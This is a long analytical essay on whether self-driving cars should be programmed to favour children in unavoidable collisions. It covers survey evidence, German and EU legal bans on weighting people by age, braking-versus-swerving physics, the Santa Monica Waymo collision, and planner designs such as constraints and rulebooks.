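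The preference for the young also varied by culture. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters by visitors' answers. The preference was much weaker in the cluster they called Eastern, which included Japan, Taiwan and several mostly Muslim countries, and much stronger in the Southern cluster, which included much of Latin America. The researchers linked the weaker preference to cultures that emphasise respect for older members of the community. The visitors had chosen to take part, and many were young, educated men, so the results do not represent any country's population.

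Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected to the Moral Machine's design in 2020 because it made people choose one side, so nobody could answer that age should not matter. When they ran studies that also offered equal treatment as an answer, people overwhelmingly chose it, for age as well as for sex and status. This seriously weakens the claim that the public wants cars to favour children. An engineer would still have to decide where the car should steer, because a car can treat people equally by minimising the total risk, always braking in a straight line or choosing at random.

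To study what people do when they are driving themselves, Leon Sütfeld and colleagues at the University of Osnabrück put 105 people in a virtual-reality car in 2017. The participants drove on a foggy suburban road with a person, animal or object in each of two lanes, and had either one or four seconds to choose a lane. A model that gave each obstacle a single value predicted most of their choices, but they chose less consistently when they had only one second, which fits Bonnefon's point about reflexes. In a 2019 study from the same university, Faulhaber and colleagues varied the ages of the figures and the sizes of the groups, and sometimes placed one group on a pavement. Drivers mostly spared the larger group, while age and being on the pavement had a limited influence.

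Even a perfect survey would not settle what a car should do. Visitors to the Moral Machine also tended to spare people of higher social status, and they spared dogs slightly more often than criminals. Hardly anybody proposes programming cars to do the same. So a majority can be wrong about which traits matter, and a defender of the child rule needs a reason to follow the majority on age but not on status. That reason will have to be a moral argument, such as those about years of life or special protection, and the rule will then rest on that argument instead of the survey.

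Kirchmair also points out that Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson, who developed the trolley problem, took people's verdicts as given and tried to explain why those verdicts change when a case changes only slightly. A survey that ignores such changes leaves out what puzzled them. Still, he thinks it would be a mistake to discard clear survey results, because most people will have to accept the rules these cars follow. That seems right, and it suggests surveys are more useful for finding out which rules people would tolerate than for choosing the rule.

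### The German ban

In 2016 Germany's transport ministry set up an ethics commission on automated driving, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. Rule 9 of its 2017 report prohibits any distinction between people in unavoidable accidents based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. The commission could only advise, but in 2021 parliament put this part of the rule into law.

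Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), requires a car with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce damage. If the system cannot avoid harming one protected interest or another, it must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not provide for any further weighting by personal characteristics.

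The third condition uses the German word *Gefährdung* (endangering), while the second uses *Schädigung* (harming). The ban therefore seems to apply whenever the car has to put one person or another at risk, even if everyone is likely to survive. It clearly applies in the test case. A planner with *w* = 1.9 is illegal, as is a filter that removes only the paths on which a child would die. A planner with *w* = 1 is legal, and may still swerve for the child if swerving carries the lower risk.

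The ban is still in force. The German government's bill to amend the Road Traffic Act, *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesregierung, 2026), changed section 1e only by adding EU approval as another way to get a car onto the road. The Bundestag adopted the bill on 26 March 2026 with amendments on other matters, such as parking and digital driving licences.

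Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), a separate decree, sets out how the authorities apply these conditions. It requires a car to detect people, animals and objects, weigh the risks in line with section 1e, and brake or swerve accordingly. The Federal Motor Transport Authority must withdraw a model's permit if the cars no longer meet section 1e, and it can require the manufacturer to give it access to software and algorithms. An inspector could therefore find a weight for children if it were written in the code.

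A preference for children would be much harder to find in an end-to-end network, which may have learned it from human drivers without any engineer intending it. The Road Traffic Act bans a system that "provides for" weighting, and it is unclear whether a learned preference counts. Crash records might not reveal the preference either. The act requires the car's owner to store data on accidents and unplanned swerves, including position, speed and acceleration, but the list does not mention whether the car had classified the person in front of it as a child.

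Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) point out in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* that the act doesn't define "personal characteristics". They doubt whether breaking a traffic rule is one, though age surely is, since the commission named it. If breaking a rule is not a personal characteristic, a manufacturer could perhaps give less weight to people who cross illegally. In the test case, this would work against the child, who is in the road, and favour the adult, who is where pedestrians belong. It would be strange if the law forbade the car to favour a 5-year-old because she is young, but let it give her less weight because she doesn't know the traffic rules.

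The German rules also cover the child in the passenger seat from the earlier case with the wall. A Mercedes representative once said that the company's self-driving cars would put their own occupants first. According to Kirchmair, the 2022 decree responded with the so-called "Mercedes rule", under which a car may not rank the protection of other road users or bystanders below that of its occupants. So a child inside the car gets no priority over a pedestrian, either for being a child or for being a passenger.

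These rules apply to few vehicles so far. The Bundestag's research service reports in *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) that no manufacturer has introduced driverless cars in Germany in significant numbers, although many cities are testing them and some companies planned to launch robotaxis there in 2026.

### Rules in the EU, the UK and the UN

The EU has a similar ban. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the requirements a fully automated vehicle must meet for type-approval, the certificate that allows a manufacturer to sell a model across the EU. Under its second annex, as quoted by Kirchmair, the driving system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans" when a risk to one human life or another is unavoidable. The system also may not treat the lives of people outside the vehicle as less important than those of people inside.

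Under the next point in the same annex, the strategy for avoiding or softening collisions should take the vulnerability of road users into account. A small child is more easily hurt than an adult in some kinds of crash, so age could affect the car's choice indirectly. This is compatible with the exclusion of age if vulnerability affects only the estimated probability of death and every death counts the same. Such a planner would not always favour the young. Older pedestrians are more likely to die than younger adults at the same impact speed, so between the 40-year-old and an 80-year-old the car would tend to spare the 80-year-old, whereas counting years of life would favour the 40-year-old.

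In March 2026 the European Commission amended the regulation. Until then, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type in the Union per year. The amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), begins to lift that limit, starting with cars that park themselves, and adds technical requirements for those cars. It does not change the annex that contains the ban.

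The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not mention choosing between people by age or any other characteristic. It requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That standard is hard to apply to the test case, because such a driver would rarely get into it and there is no agreement on what they would do there. If British ministers wanted a ban like the German one, they would naturally put it in the statement.

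The UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted a regulation on automated driving systems at its session of 22–26 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks such rules. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* (2026) describes common requirements for validation, safety management and monitoring after cars are on the road. A companion proposal is meant for countries that use a different UN treaty. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, *ADS* (2026), it would require manufacturers to document a full safety case, a structured argument that the system can drive safely, and to test the system in simulation, on tracks and on roads. The summary contains nothing about ranking people. A new UN regulation takes effect at least six months after the UN notifies the member countries, so this one was not yet in force at the start of December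 2026.

In 2023, Kirchmair found no federal or state rule on moral dilemmas in the United States, where Waymo runs most of its cars. He gives the example of Arizona, whose law requires a driverless car to reach a "minimal risk condition" if its system fails, which generally means stopping safely. The law does not cover a choice between two people.

### Whether numbers may count

A ban on weighing people by age can still allow a planner to count them. Suppose two children are in the road and one adult is on the pavement, with the same probabilities as before. Braking leads to 1.8 expected deaths and swerving to 0.95. A planner that adds up the risks and gives everyone equal weight will swerve. It would do the same for two adults in the road, so its choice does not depend on age.

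Rule 9 of the German commission is difficult to apply here. It forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Under the same rule, those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice uninvolved people. An adult on the pavement seems to be uninvolved, and if so, the rule forbids the swerve however many children are in the road. The commission's members could not agree on the reasons for the rule. Some relied on a judgment about hijacked aircraft, in which the Constitutional Court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because doing so treats them as mere instruments.

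Parliament left all of this out of the Road Traffic Act. The law firm CMS notes in *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* that the act does not explicitly prohibit "quantitative assessments". Kriebitz and colleagues think it plausible that the act still follows the commission and the court in refusing to offset lives, and they ask for a clear statement. The EU regulation has no explicit rule about numbers either. It requires a car to minimise risks to its occupants and other road users, and Kirchmair says it is a matter of interpretation whether this includes steering towards the smaller group.

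Kirchmair objects to this silence. He argues that a choice between lives belongs to the legislature, because the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect life. Without a rule on numbers, manufacturers will decide, and they have little reason to discuss the matter openly because doing so does not help sell cars. He also thinks the comparison with hijacked aircraft is misleading. Shooting down an airliner would almost certainly kill everyone on board, whereas programming a car usually involves comparing probabilities of harm.

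In his positive argument, Kirchmair imagines people choosing a policy before they know which group they will be in. Because all road users face similar risks, each is more likely to end up in the larger group and so has reason to want cars that protect it. If the state forbids this, more people will die than necessary, and Kirchmair believes the state would have to justify those deaths too. He concludes that the state's duty to protect life may favour the larger group even when someone in the smaller group is almost certain to die.

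The argument is persuasive when both groups are in the road. It is less persuasive when one group is on the pavement, because someone who mostly walks gains less from such a policy than someone who mostly drives. Kirchmair also cites the Moscow theatre siege, where the European Court of Human Rights accepted the use of a dangerous gas against hostage-takers, partly because the hostages had a real chance of survival. He concedes that the gas was also meant to save the hostages it endangered. Swerving, however, does not help the adult on the pavement, whose chance of survival in the test case is only 0.05.

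The same argument might also support counting age, since a person who did not know whether she would be 5 or 40 might well choose the policy that saved the most years of life. One reply starts from the commission's view that minimising the number of victims might be acceptable if the programming "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure". Minimising the number of victims comes close to meeting that condition, at least among people who use the roads in similar ways, but favouring children does not, because it lowers the risk to the 5-year-old by raising the risk to the 40-year-old. This is a good reason for the law to treat numbers and age differently, though it will not convince someone who cares about risk over a whole life.

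### Driving more slowly near children

None of these bans stops a car from taking special care around children. German traffic regulations require drivers to rule out endangering children, older people and those who need help, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake. The same numbered item of Section 1e that bans weighing personal characteristics also requires an autonomous car to obey the traffic rules that apply to drivers. So an autonomous car in Germany must take more care around a child at the kerb than around an adult, but may not favour the child once it can no longer avoid endangering one of them.

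The two requirements are consistent because they concern different uses of a child's age. A child is more likely than an adult to run into the road without looking. The German operating decree requires the car to predict how the people around it will move, and allowing for sudden movements by a 5-year-old makes that prediction more accurate without placing a higher value on her life. Slowing down in response puts nobody in greater danger. The car usually needs less of this caution around a 17-year-old, and may need more around a confused 40-year-old wandering near the kerb.

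Designers can also protect children without identifying them as children. The EU's 2026 rules for self-parking cars require each manufacturer to specify the smallest vulnerable road user that the car can detect and react to. Testers place an object of that size around the car and on its route, including behind curves and on ramps, and the car has to stop for it. In a car park, small children are the most likely to benefit, but the car only needs to detect that something is there.

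In a modular system, an engineer could keep the two uses apart. The parts that predict movement and set the speed would receive the label "child", but the software would remove it before comparing paths on which somebody may die. The car would still sometimes mistake a child for an adult, but the error would affect how cautiously it drove, not how much weight the software gave to that person's life. An end-to-end network has no obvious point at which to remove the label, so its engineers would have to test it with pairs of simulated scenes that differ only in the person's age, adjusting each figure's size and movement to keep the physical risks the same.

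## Choosing between swerving and braking

The child rule makes the car swerve, which can be worse for the child than braking. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 km/h on a dry road, and a child is 4 m ahead when the car starts to react. The car cannot stop in 4 m, so the rule applies and it swerves. But at 30 km/h it needs about 6 m of road to move 2 m sideways, so it hits the child at close to 30 km/h. Hard braking in a straight line would have cut the impact speed to about 9 km/h.

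### One budget of grip

A car can change its speed or direction only by pushing against the road with its tyres, and a tyre that pushes too hard starts to slide. In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019), the philosopher Rebecca Davnall explains that braking and steering share the limited force a tyre can exert without sliding. She adds that a sliding tyre grips less well than a rolling one, so a car that exceeds that limit becomes worse at both braking and steering.

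The budget limits the car's acceleration in any direction to about μg. Here μ is the coefficient of friction, about 0.8 on a dry road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². For a car travelling at speed v, this gives two simple distances:

- If the car uses all its grip to brake, it stops in v²/(2μg).
- If it uses all its grip to steer, it moves sideways by a distance d while travelling v√(2d/(μg)) along the road.

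Doubling the speed therefore doubles the road needed to swerve but quadruples the road needed to stop. In the table, d is 2 m, roughly the width of a car. The last column is for a car that must also be pointing straight ahead again once it has moved 2 m sideways.

| Speed | Road needed to stop | Road needed to move 2 m sideways | Road needed to move 2 m and straighten up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.4 m | 6.0 m | 8.4 m |
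| 40 km/h | 7.9 m | 7.9 m | 11.2 m |
| 50 km/h | 12.3 m | 9.9 m | 14.0 m |
| 60 km/h | 17.7 m | 11.9 m | 16.8 m |
| 80 km/h | 31.5 m | 15.9 m | 22.4 m |

A car needs less road to stop than to swerve 2 m at speeds below about 40 km/h, and more at higher speeds. Below 40 km/h, any child who is too close for the car to stop is therefore also too close for it to swerve, so a rule that applies only when the car cannot stop would not help. At 60 km/h the rule could help when the child is between 11.9 and 17.7 m ahead, because the car can swerve in time but cannot stop.

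Swerving needs less road than braking above a crossover speed of 2√(2μgd), where μ is the coefficient of friction, g is gravitational acceleration and d is how far the car must move sideways. With μ at 0.8, the crossover is about 29 km/h if the child is near the edge of the car's path and the car has to move only 1 m. It is the same for a 2 m swerve on a slippery road with μ at 0.4, because halving the grip doubles the stopping distance but lengthens the swerve by only 41%. Straightening up raises the crossover speed. A car that has just moved 2 m at the limit of its grip is still travelling sideways at about 20 km/h, and it will end up 4 m from its original line, well onto the pavement. If it has only 2 m of width to use, braking needs less road up to about 57 km/h.

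Detailed simulations give similar figures. Esquer, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Study of the Application of Steering Support Systems*, simulated a compact car with limits on how far and how fast the steering wheel could turn. Braking worked better below 30 km/h and steering better above 60 km/h for a sideways move of about 2 m. Between those speeds, the better choice depended on how far the car had to move sideways.

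The researchers also simulated a pedestrian running at 8 km/h into the middle of the car's path. Steering failed at every speed, while braking prevented the collision up to 40 km/h. This was probably partly because the simulation assumed that the system could not react until the pedestrian was within a metre of the car's path, and that it always steered left, the way the pedestrian was running. But a child who dashes into the road is more like this runner than like a stationary obstacle.

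### What the sums leave out

The calculated distances start from the moment the tyres reach their limit of grip. A real car must first detect the child and choose a path, and at 60 km/h a half-second delay adds more than 8 m to both the braking and swerving distances.

Steering also takes time to build up. In *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System*, van der Ploeg, Wouters and colleagues (2022) report testing a Renault Espace at 65 km/h. With steering alone, the car moved aside noticeably later than when it turned by braking the wheels on one side. It then overshot, ending up two lanes to the left instead of one. This was a preliminary test with a controller that had not been carefully tuned, so a finished product should do better. Still, an error of one lane's width beside a pavement could put the car among people who were not in its planned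 path.

Braking helps even when the car cannot stop in time, and this is the most important fact that a rule of always swerving leaves out. Suppose the car is doing 50 km/h and the child is 10 m ahead. The car has just enough room to swerve clear, or it can brake and hit the child at about 22 km/h. In a study that Davnall quotes, Rosén and Sander found that a pedestrian's risk of death is more than five times as high at 50 km/h as at 30 km/h. The risk at 22 km/h should be lower still. If a failed swerve means hitting the child at 50 km/h, then even with an empty pavement, swerving is safer for the child only if it fails less than one time in five.

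### Davnall's argument for always braking

Davnall argues that a self-driving car in a trolley-style case should always brake in a straight line. In her version of the problem, a well-maintained car is about to crash and will hit something whether it swerves or not, and no other vehicle is involved. She argues that this is not a real dilemma, because braking in a straight line is a controlled manoeuvre and swerving is not.

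She starts from the point that the outcome of either path is uncertain, so a car can only compare risks. The main source of risk is the car's speed, and braking in a straight line reduces speed fastest. A car that swerves must either brake less, which makes any collision harder, or risk a skid. If it spins, it may crash side-on, which is much worse for the people inside. She cites figures that put a driver's risk of death in a 30 mph crash at 3% for a frontal impact and 25% for an impact on the driver's side.

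Davnall adds that a swerving car is hard for other people to predict. If a group of schoolchildren runs into the road, some of them may jump back towards the pavement just as the car steers that way. To justify the swerve, the car would need to establish that it was heading for something much less bad, but its sensors cannot detect a person standing behind another or determine how a kerb or verge will affect the wheels. Her argument rests on physics and missing information, so it would hold even if staying in lane had no moral importance in itself.

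Below 40 km/h, the calculations agree with everything she says, but some of her claims are too strong at higher speeds. She says that the braking and steering forces add together, but they act at right angles, so they combine by Pythagoras's theorem. A car that uses 60% of its grip for steering still has 80% for braking, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. At 60 km/h, that car would move 2 m sideways in 12.7 m of road, less than a metre more than it would need without braking, while its forward speed fell to about 39 km/h. Goodall (2014) had already noted in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that combining braking with swerving is often more effective than braking alone at highway speeds.

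Even when a car is too close to a child to stop, it can sometimes avoid the child without swerving violently. The swerve is easiest, though, when braking would leave the slowest impact. If the child is 16 m ahead of a car doing 60 km/h, the car can move 2 m aside with little more than half its grip, while braking would cut the impact speed to about 19 km/h. If the child is only 12 m ahead, the same swerve would take almost all the grip there is, and braking would leave an impact at 34 km/h.

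*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a newer simulation study, also counts against always braking. Strategies that included steering avoided 81% of collisions, compared with 45% for an emergency stop alone, and halved the impact speed of the remaining collisions. Above about 56 km/h, an emergency stop avoided no collisions. The study simulated 1,165 combinations of speed and time before impact and gave rare situations as much weight as common ones, so the gap between the strategies could be quite different on real roads. When impact was 0.7 seconds away or less, no strategy avoided more than 27% of collisions.

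Davnall considers an empty car on a straight road with flat verges, when the only person nearby steps out in front of it. She objects to swerving even here, because the car would have to be sure of its grip and that the verge hid no bumps or ditches. But she has already said that driving decisions are about risk, and a car that compares risks does not need to be sure. If its sensors show a clear lane beside the child and the swerve is gentle enough, swerving can be less risky than braking.

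Davnall's conclusion is much stronger when there is somebody on the pavement. The test case also requires a surprisingly high speed, because it assumes a 0.90 probability that the car kills the child even after braking. Davnall mentions the familiar figure, which she calls a simplification, that a pedestrian hit at 40 mph (64 km/h) has an 80% chance of dying. If a car brakes as hard as it can over the distance it would need to swerve 2 m, and still hits the child at 64 km/h, it must have started at about 88 km/h. A small child may die in a slower impact, which would lower the starting speed needed. But a car that could face this choice is probably going much too fast for a street where children are likely to run out.

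### The collision in Santa Monica

The Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 was going much more slowly. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and was driving empty at 17 mph (27 km/h) past a queue of five vehicles in the opposite lane. A 9-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car braked and hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

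Swerving would hardly have helped her. She was crossing from the car's left to its right and had almost cleared its path. If the car had swerved right, it would have followed her towards the kerb. Swerving left would have taken it behind her but towards the queue. The company's crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, also describes stopped vehicles on that side.

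Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that its car's impact speed was under 6 mph and that, according to a peer-reviewed model, an attentive human driver's would have been about 14 mph. If the model is right, the car reacted much better than a person would have. But the comparison puts the human "in this same situation", which presumably means already doing 17 mph. It doesn't show whether a careful driver would have been going that fast past a queue of cars outside a school.

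NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes an investigation into whether the car exercised appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones, and whether it keeps to speed limits there. The NTSB found that the collision happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 m) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, so the car's speed was legal at the point of impact. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published these findings in March.

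Driving slightly slower might have prevented the collision. Braking equally hard over the same distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, whatever the starting speed. Here the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph or less, a reduction of at least 17² − 6², or 253. Since 15² is only 225, on this rough calculation a car doing 15 mph would have stopped before it reached her.

### Other encounters and newer work on steering

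This was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child, according to federal records cited in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. In August 2026, a two-year-old fell on a crossing in San Francisco as a Waymo car was moving off from a stop sign. The car stopped about 13 feet (4 m) away. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that her father had pushed a stroller in front of the car and thought she "could have very easily been killed". Waymo says the car had detected them and stopped before he did so, but braking was the right response on either account.

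Sudden braking has risks too. Maxwell also mentions an empty Waymo car in Denver that stopped abruptly and set off a chain-reaction crash among three human-driven cars. The police blamed one of the drivers for following too closely. Davnall restricts her main argument to cases with a single vehicle partly for this reason, and accepts that an emergency stop in front of a tailgater may do more harm than gentler braking.

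Companies and researchers are still considering swerving. A Waymo patent application published in November 2026 describes a system that reads people's posture to recognise when a pedestrian or cyclist is falling, so that the car could brake or swerve, according to road.cc's *New patent enables driverless taxis to brake or swerve* (2026). The application does not show that any car on the road does this, but it suggests that Waymo wants to keep both options.

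Waymo (2026) introduced a new model of a careful, competent human driver, developed with the Delft University of Technology, to judge how well its cars avoid crashes. In a similar model, described in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), the driver mostly brakes at low speeds, and swerves or combines swerving with braking at high speeds. A company that judged its cars against such a driver would not be able to treat braking as the right response in every situation.

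Swerving automatically in a real car is still difficult. Engineers often plan such manoeuvres with model predictive control, in which a computer repeatedly simulates the next few seconds and picks the best sequence of commands. In *Dodging the Moose*, Gharavi, Baldi and colleagues (2026) write that this takes so much computation that running it in real time for sudden obstacles was an unsolved problem. They used an experimental electric car to test, at various speeds, a planner that starts with the sharpest steering the car can manage. Their obstacle did not move, so it was much easier to avoid than a running child would be.

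One algorithm in *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) follows a sensible order of preference. The car steers only if braking cannot prevent the collision. If steering cannot prevent it either, the car brakes to reduce the impact speed as much as possible. This would protect the child in the road better than "always swerve", because the car swerves only when swerving can prevent the collision. However, the study used the algorithm only for people travelling along the road. An engineer who extended it to a child crossing the road would still have to add a condition about people on the pavement.

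### Slowing down earlier

A car can protect children much more reliably by driving slowly before any child is in its path. Suppose a child steps out from between parked cars 8 m ahead, and the brakes take effect half a second later. A car doing 40 km/h travels 5.6 m in that half-second and hits the child at about 33 km/h. A car doing 30 km/h travels only 4.2 m before braking and hits the child at about 11 km/h. At 28 km/h, the car would stop in time.

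Slowing from 40 km/h to 30 for the 200 m past a school adds only six seconds to the trip and doesn't put anyone on the pavement at risk. A school on the map or a row of parked cars is enough reason to slow down, even if the car hasn't seen a child. Davnall recommends similar caution on narrow roads and sharp bends, where the car should go slowly enough to stay in its lane during an emergency stop.

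Engineers still have to make such precautions work, which Waymo has found hard with school buses, and decide how slowly the car should go. With the same half-second delay, a car could stop for a child who steps out 3 m ahead only if it were going no faster than about 14 km/h. At 30 km/h, it would reach the child before its brakes or steering had any effect. Yet few passengers would accept 14 km/h on every street with parked cars.

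## Encoding the rule in full with constraints and rankings

Careful driving makes the test case rarer but can't rule it out, so an engineer who believes in the child rule still has to program it into the planner. A full encoding must make the planner spare the child however many adults are on the pavement. Engineers have three standard ways to make one aim binding.

Let *c*(*p*) be the risk that path *p* poses to children and *a*(*p*) the risk it poses to everyone else, both in expected deaths. In the test case, braking has *c* = 0.90 and *a* = 0, while swerving has *c* = 0 and *a* = 0.95. A real car can only estimate these numbers, but here they are exact.

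- Hard constraint: among the paths with *c*(*p*) ≤ ε, choose the one with the lowest *a*(*p*).
- Lexical priority: find the lowest *c*(*p*) of any path, then choose the lowest *a*(*p*) among the paths that have exactly that value.
- Large penalty: choose the path with the lowest *w* × *c*(*p*) + *a*(*p*), where *w* is very large.

The limit ε is the highest risk to a child that the engineers will tolerate, and like Leben's threshold for harm it has to be above zero. Let ε be 0.10 and *w* be 100. The hard constraint then rules out braking, which puts the child's risk at 0.90, and leaves the swerve. Lexical priority also selects the swerve, because it reduces the child's risk to 0, and doesn't consider the adult's risk. With the penalty, braking scores 90 and swerving scores 0.95, where lower is better. All three versions therefore swerve, so we need variations on the case to see how they differ.

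| What the car meets if it swerves | Hard constraint, ε = 0.10 | Lexical priority | Penalty, *w* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adult on the pavement | Swerve | Swerve | Swerve |
| Ten adults on the pavement | Swerve | Swerve | Swerve |
| A hundred adults on the pavement | Swerve | Swerve | Brake |
| Another child on the pavement | No permitted path | Brake | Brake |
| A wall, with a child passenger | No permitted path | Swerve | Swerve |

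Only lexical priority gives an answer in every row without ever letting adults outweigh a child. It is the least-risk reading of the rule, except that it uses expected deaths instead of the chance of any death and breaks ties by adult risk.

### Duties as constraints

In 2015 the Stanford engineers Chris Gerdes and Sarah Thornton pointed out that control theory can treat a duty that holds whatever the consequences as a constraint, and consequences that people weigh against each other as costs. Someone who believes in the child rule would therefore make the child's safety a constraint and the adult's safety a cost.

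The mapping doesn't determine which duties should be constraints, and Gerdes has since argued for a constraint that would make the car brake instead of swerving in the test case. He told Stanford HAI in 2023 that a car owes a duty of care to all road users and may not choose an action that violates it. If somebody runs a red light in front of the car, the car should do everything physically possible to avoid that person, but "without dragging anybody else into it". This constraint changes the formula only by limiting *a*(*p*) instead of *c*(*p*).

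Gerdes describes the person in the car's way as the one who created the conflict, a description that fits a driver who runs a red light better than it fits a 5-year-old. But the adult on the pavement has the same claim not to be drawn into the conflict whether or not the child is to blame. Millan-Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse (2020), in *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles*, report a similar view in criminal law, that programming a car to hit someone who was going to be harmed anyway may be justifiable if done to protect more people, but programming it to swerve into an unaware passer-by is not.

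Their own design lets the car's owner choose one of six ethical theories, each of which ranks eight concerns. In an unavoidable collision, the car compares the possible manoeuvres with the owner's preferences and the stored legal requirements, and carries out the manoeuvre that satisfies the most constraints. Counting constraints would not encode the child rule in full, because the car could choose a manoeuvre that broke only the constraint protecting the child over one that broke two minor constraints.

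Constraints can also be too weak if they apply to averages. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) train a driving system by trial and error to maximize reward while keeping its expected ethical risk, added up over time, below a threshold. The risk combines the probability of a collision with the severity of the harm, for all road users. During training, the weight given to that risk rises as long as the system exceeds the threshold. This is a sensible way to make ordinary driving safer, but the limit applies to expected risk over many situations. A system could satisfy it and still hit the child in the test case, because that one case would hardly affect the average.

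### When no path is permitted

The hard constraint fails in the last two rows of the table because every path puts a child at a risk above 0.10. The failure is worst in the case with the wall, where swerving cuts the risk to a child from 0.90 to 0.40. A believer in the rule would plainly want the car to swerve, but the constraint forbids both paths equally.

Engineers usually respond by softening the constraint. They let the planner exceed the limit by some amount *s* and penalize each unit of *s* heavily, so the hard constraint becomes a large penalty in the situations where the rule matters most. *Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications* (2025) describes a more flexible version, in which engineers rank several combinations of hard and soft constraints by priority. For the child rule, the planner could first try to protect everyone, then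 only children if that fails, and finally treat both constraints as soft. That order would work in all five rows, although the last stage would still need a formula for comparing one child's risk with another's.

An emergency manoeuvre doesn't solve the problem either. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz et al., 2026) describes a system in which a separate check must approve any path that deliberately breaks a rule. If the check rejects the path, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision, but no such manoeuvre exists in the test case.

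A hard limit also makes tiny differences decisive. Suppose one path has a child risk of 0.101 and endangers nobody else, while another has a child risk of 0.099 and is certain to kill an adult. With ε at 0.10, the constraint rules out the first path, so the car takes the second and kills the adult. Below the limit, the child's risk doesn't count at all, so the car would accept a child risk of 0.099 instead of 0.001 to reduce the adult's risk by any amount.

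### Rulebooks

Developers of self-driving cars have already used lexical priority. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method that nuTonomy, a company then owned by Aptiv, used on its cars. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, with 0 for full compliance, and a rulebook ranks the rules. If the rules are ranked in a single order, the car compares two outcomes on the top rule and moves down to the next only if they tie.

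Censi and his co-authors deliberately treat no outcome as infeasible. The car has to take the least bad option even when every option is terrible, so their rules measure how badly the car breaks them. A speed-limit rule, for example, is more useful if it accounts for how long the car speeds and by how much than if it gives any speeding a score of 1. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a person will at least slow down.

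They present their examples as simplified, and the result in this one depends heavily on the choice of measure. When a car hits someone much lighter than itself, the energy it transfers is roughly proportional to that person's weight. At the same impact speed, an 18 kg child would receive about a quarter as much energy as a 72 kg adult. A rulebook that put everyone under this rule would make the car steer towards the child. Ranking energy transferred to children above energy transferred to adults would prevent that and produce the swerve in the test case.

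In one experiment, the researchers gave the planner false information that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h) and could brake only moderately, so it could not avoid hitting one of them. When all collisions had the same rank, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more distance to slow down. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked higher than others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there at a higher speed. Changing only the ranking changed which vehicle the car hit. An engineer could encode the child rule in the same way, by ranking collisions according to whether the victim is a child.

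A rulebook does not have to rank every pair of rules. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) distinguishes comparable rules, where one has priority, from rules that are equivalent or incomparable. If harm to children and harm to adults are incomparable, neither braking nor swerving is better in the test case, and the engineers have to add something before the planner can choose. If the two are equivalent, Censi and colleagues allow engineers to merge them into a weighted sum with any positive weights, so somebody still has to choose *w*.

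NuTonomy's production rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering driving in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups. They put human safety at the top and considered the rest of the order open to discussion. They thought safety and liability priorities should come from public regulation after an informed debate, not from engineers. The child rule would divide the top group by age, which German and EU regulators have decided against.

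### Searching in rank order

A rulebook ranks paths, but the planner still has to find the best one. If it has a short list of candidates, this is easy, because a program can sort them by child risk and then by adult risk in a single line of code. Many planners instead search a continuous range of steering and braking commands, using model predictive control. The lexicographic version of this method searches several times in each cycle:

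1. Find the lowest achievable child risk, *c*\*.
2. Find the lowest adult risk among paths with *c*(*p*) = *c*\*.
3. Keep both values fixed and find the path that is best for speed and comfort.

In 2020, Hong Wang and colleagues published what they called an ethical decision-making platform, based on this kind of control. Li and Okhrin describe an earlier planner that ranks road users and reduces their collision risk in that order. Ranking children first in such a planner would encode the child rule.

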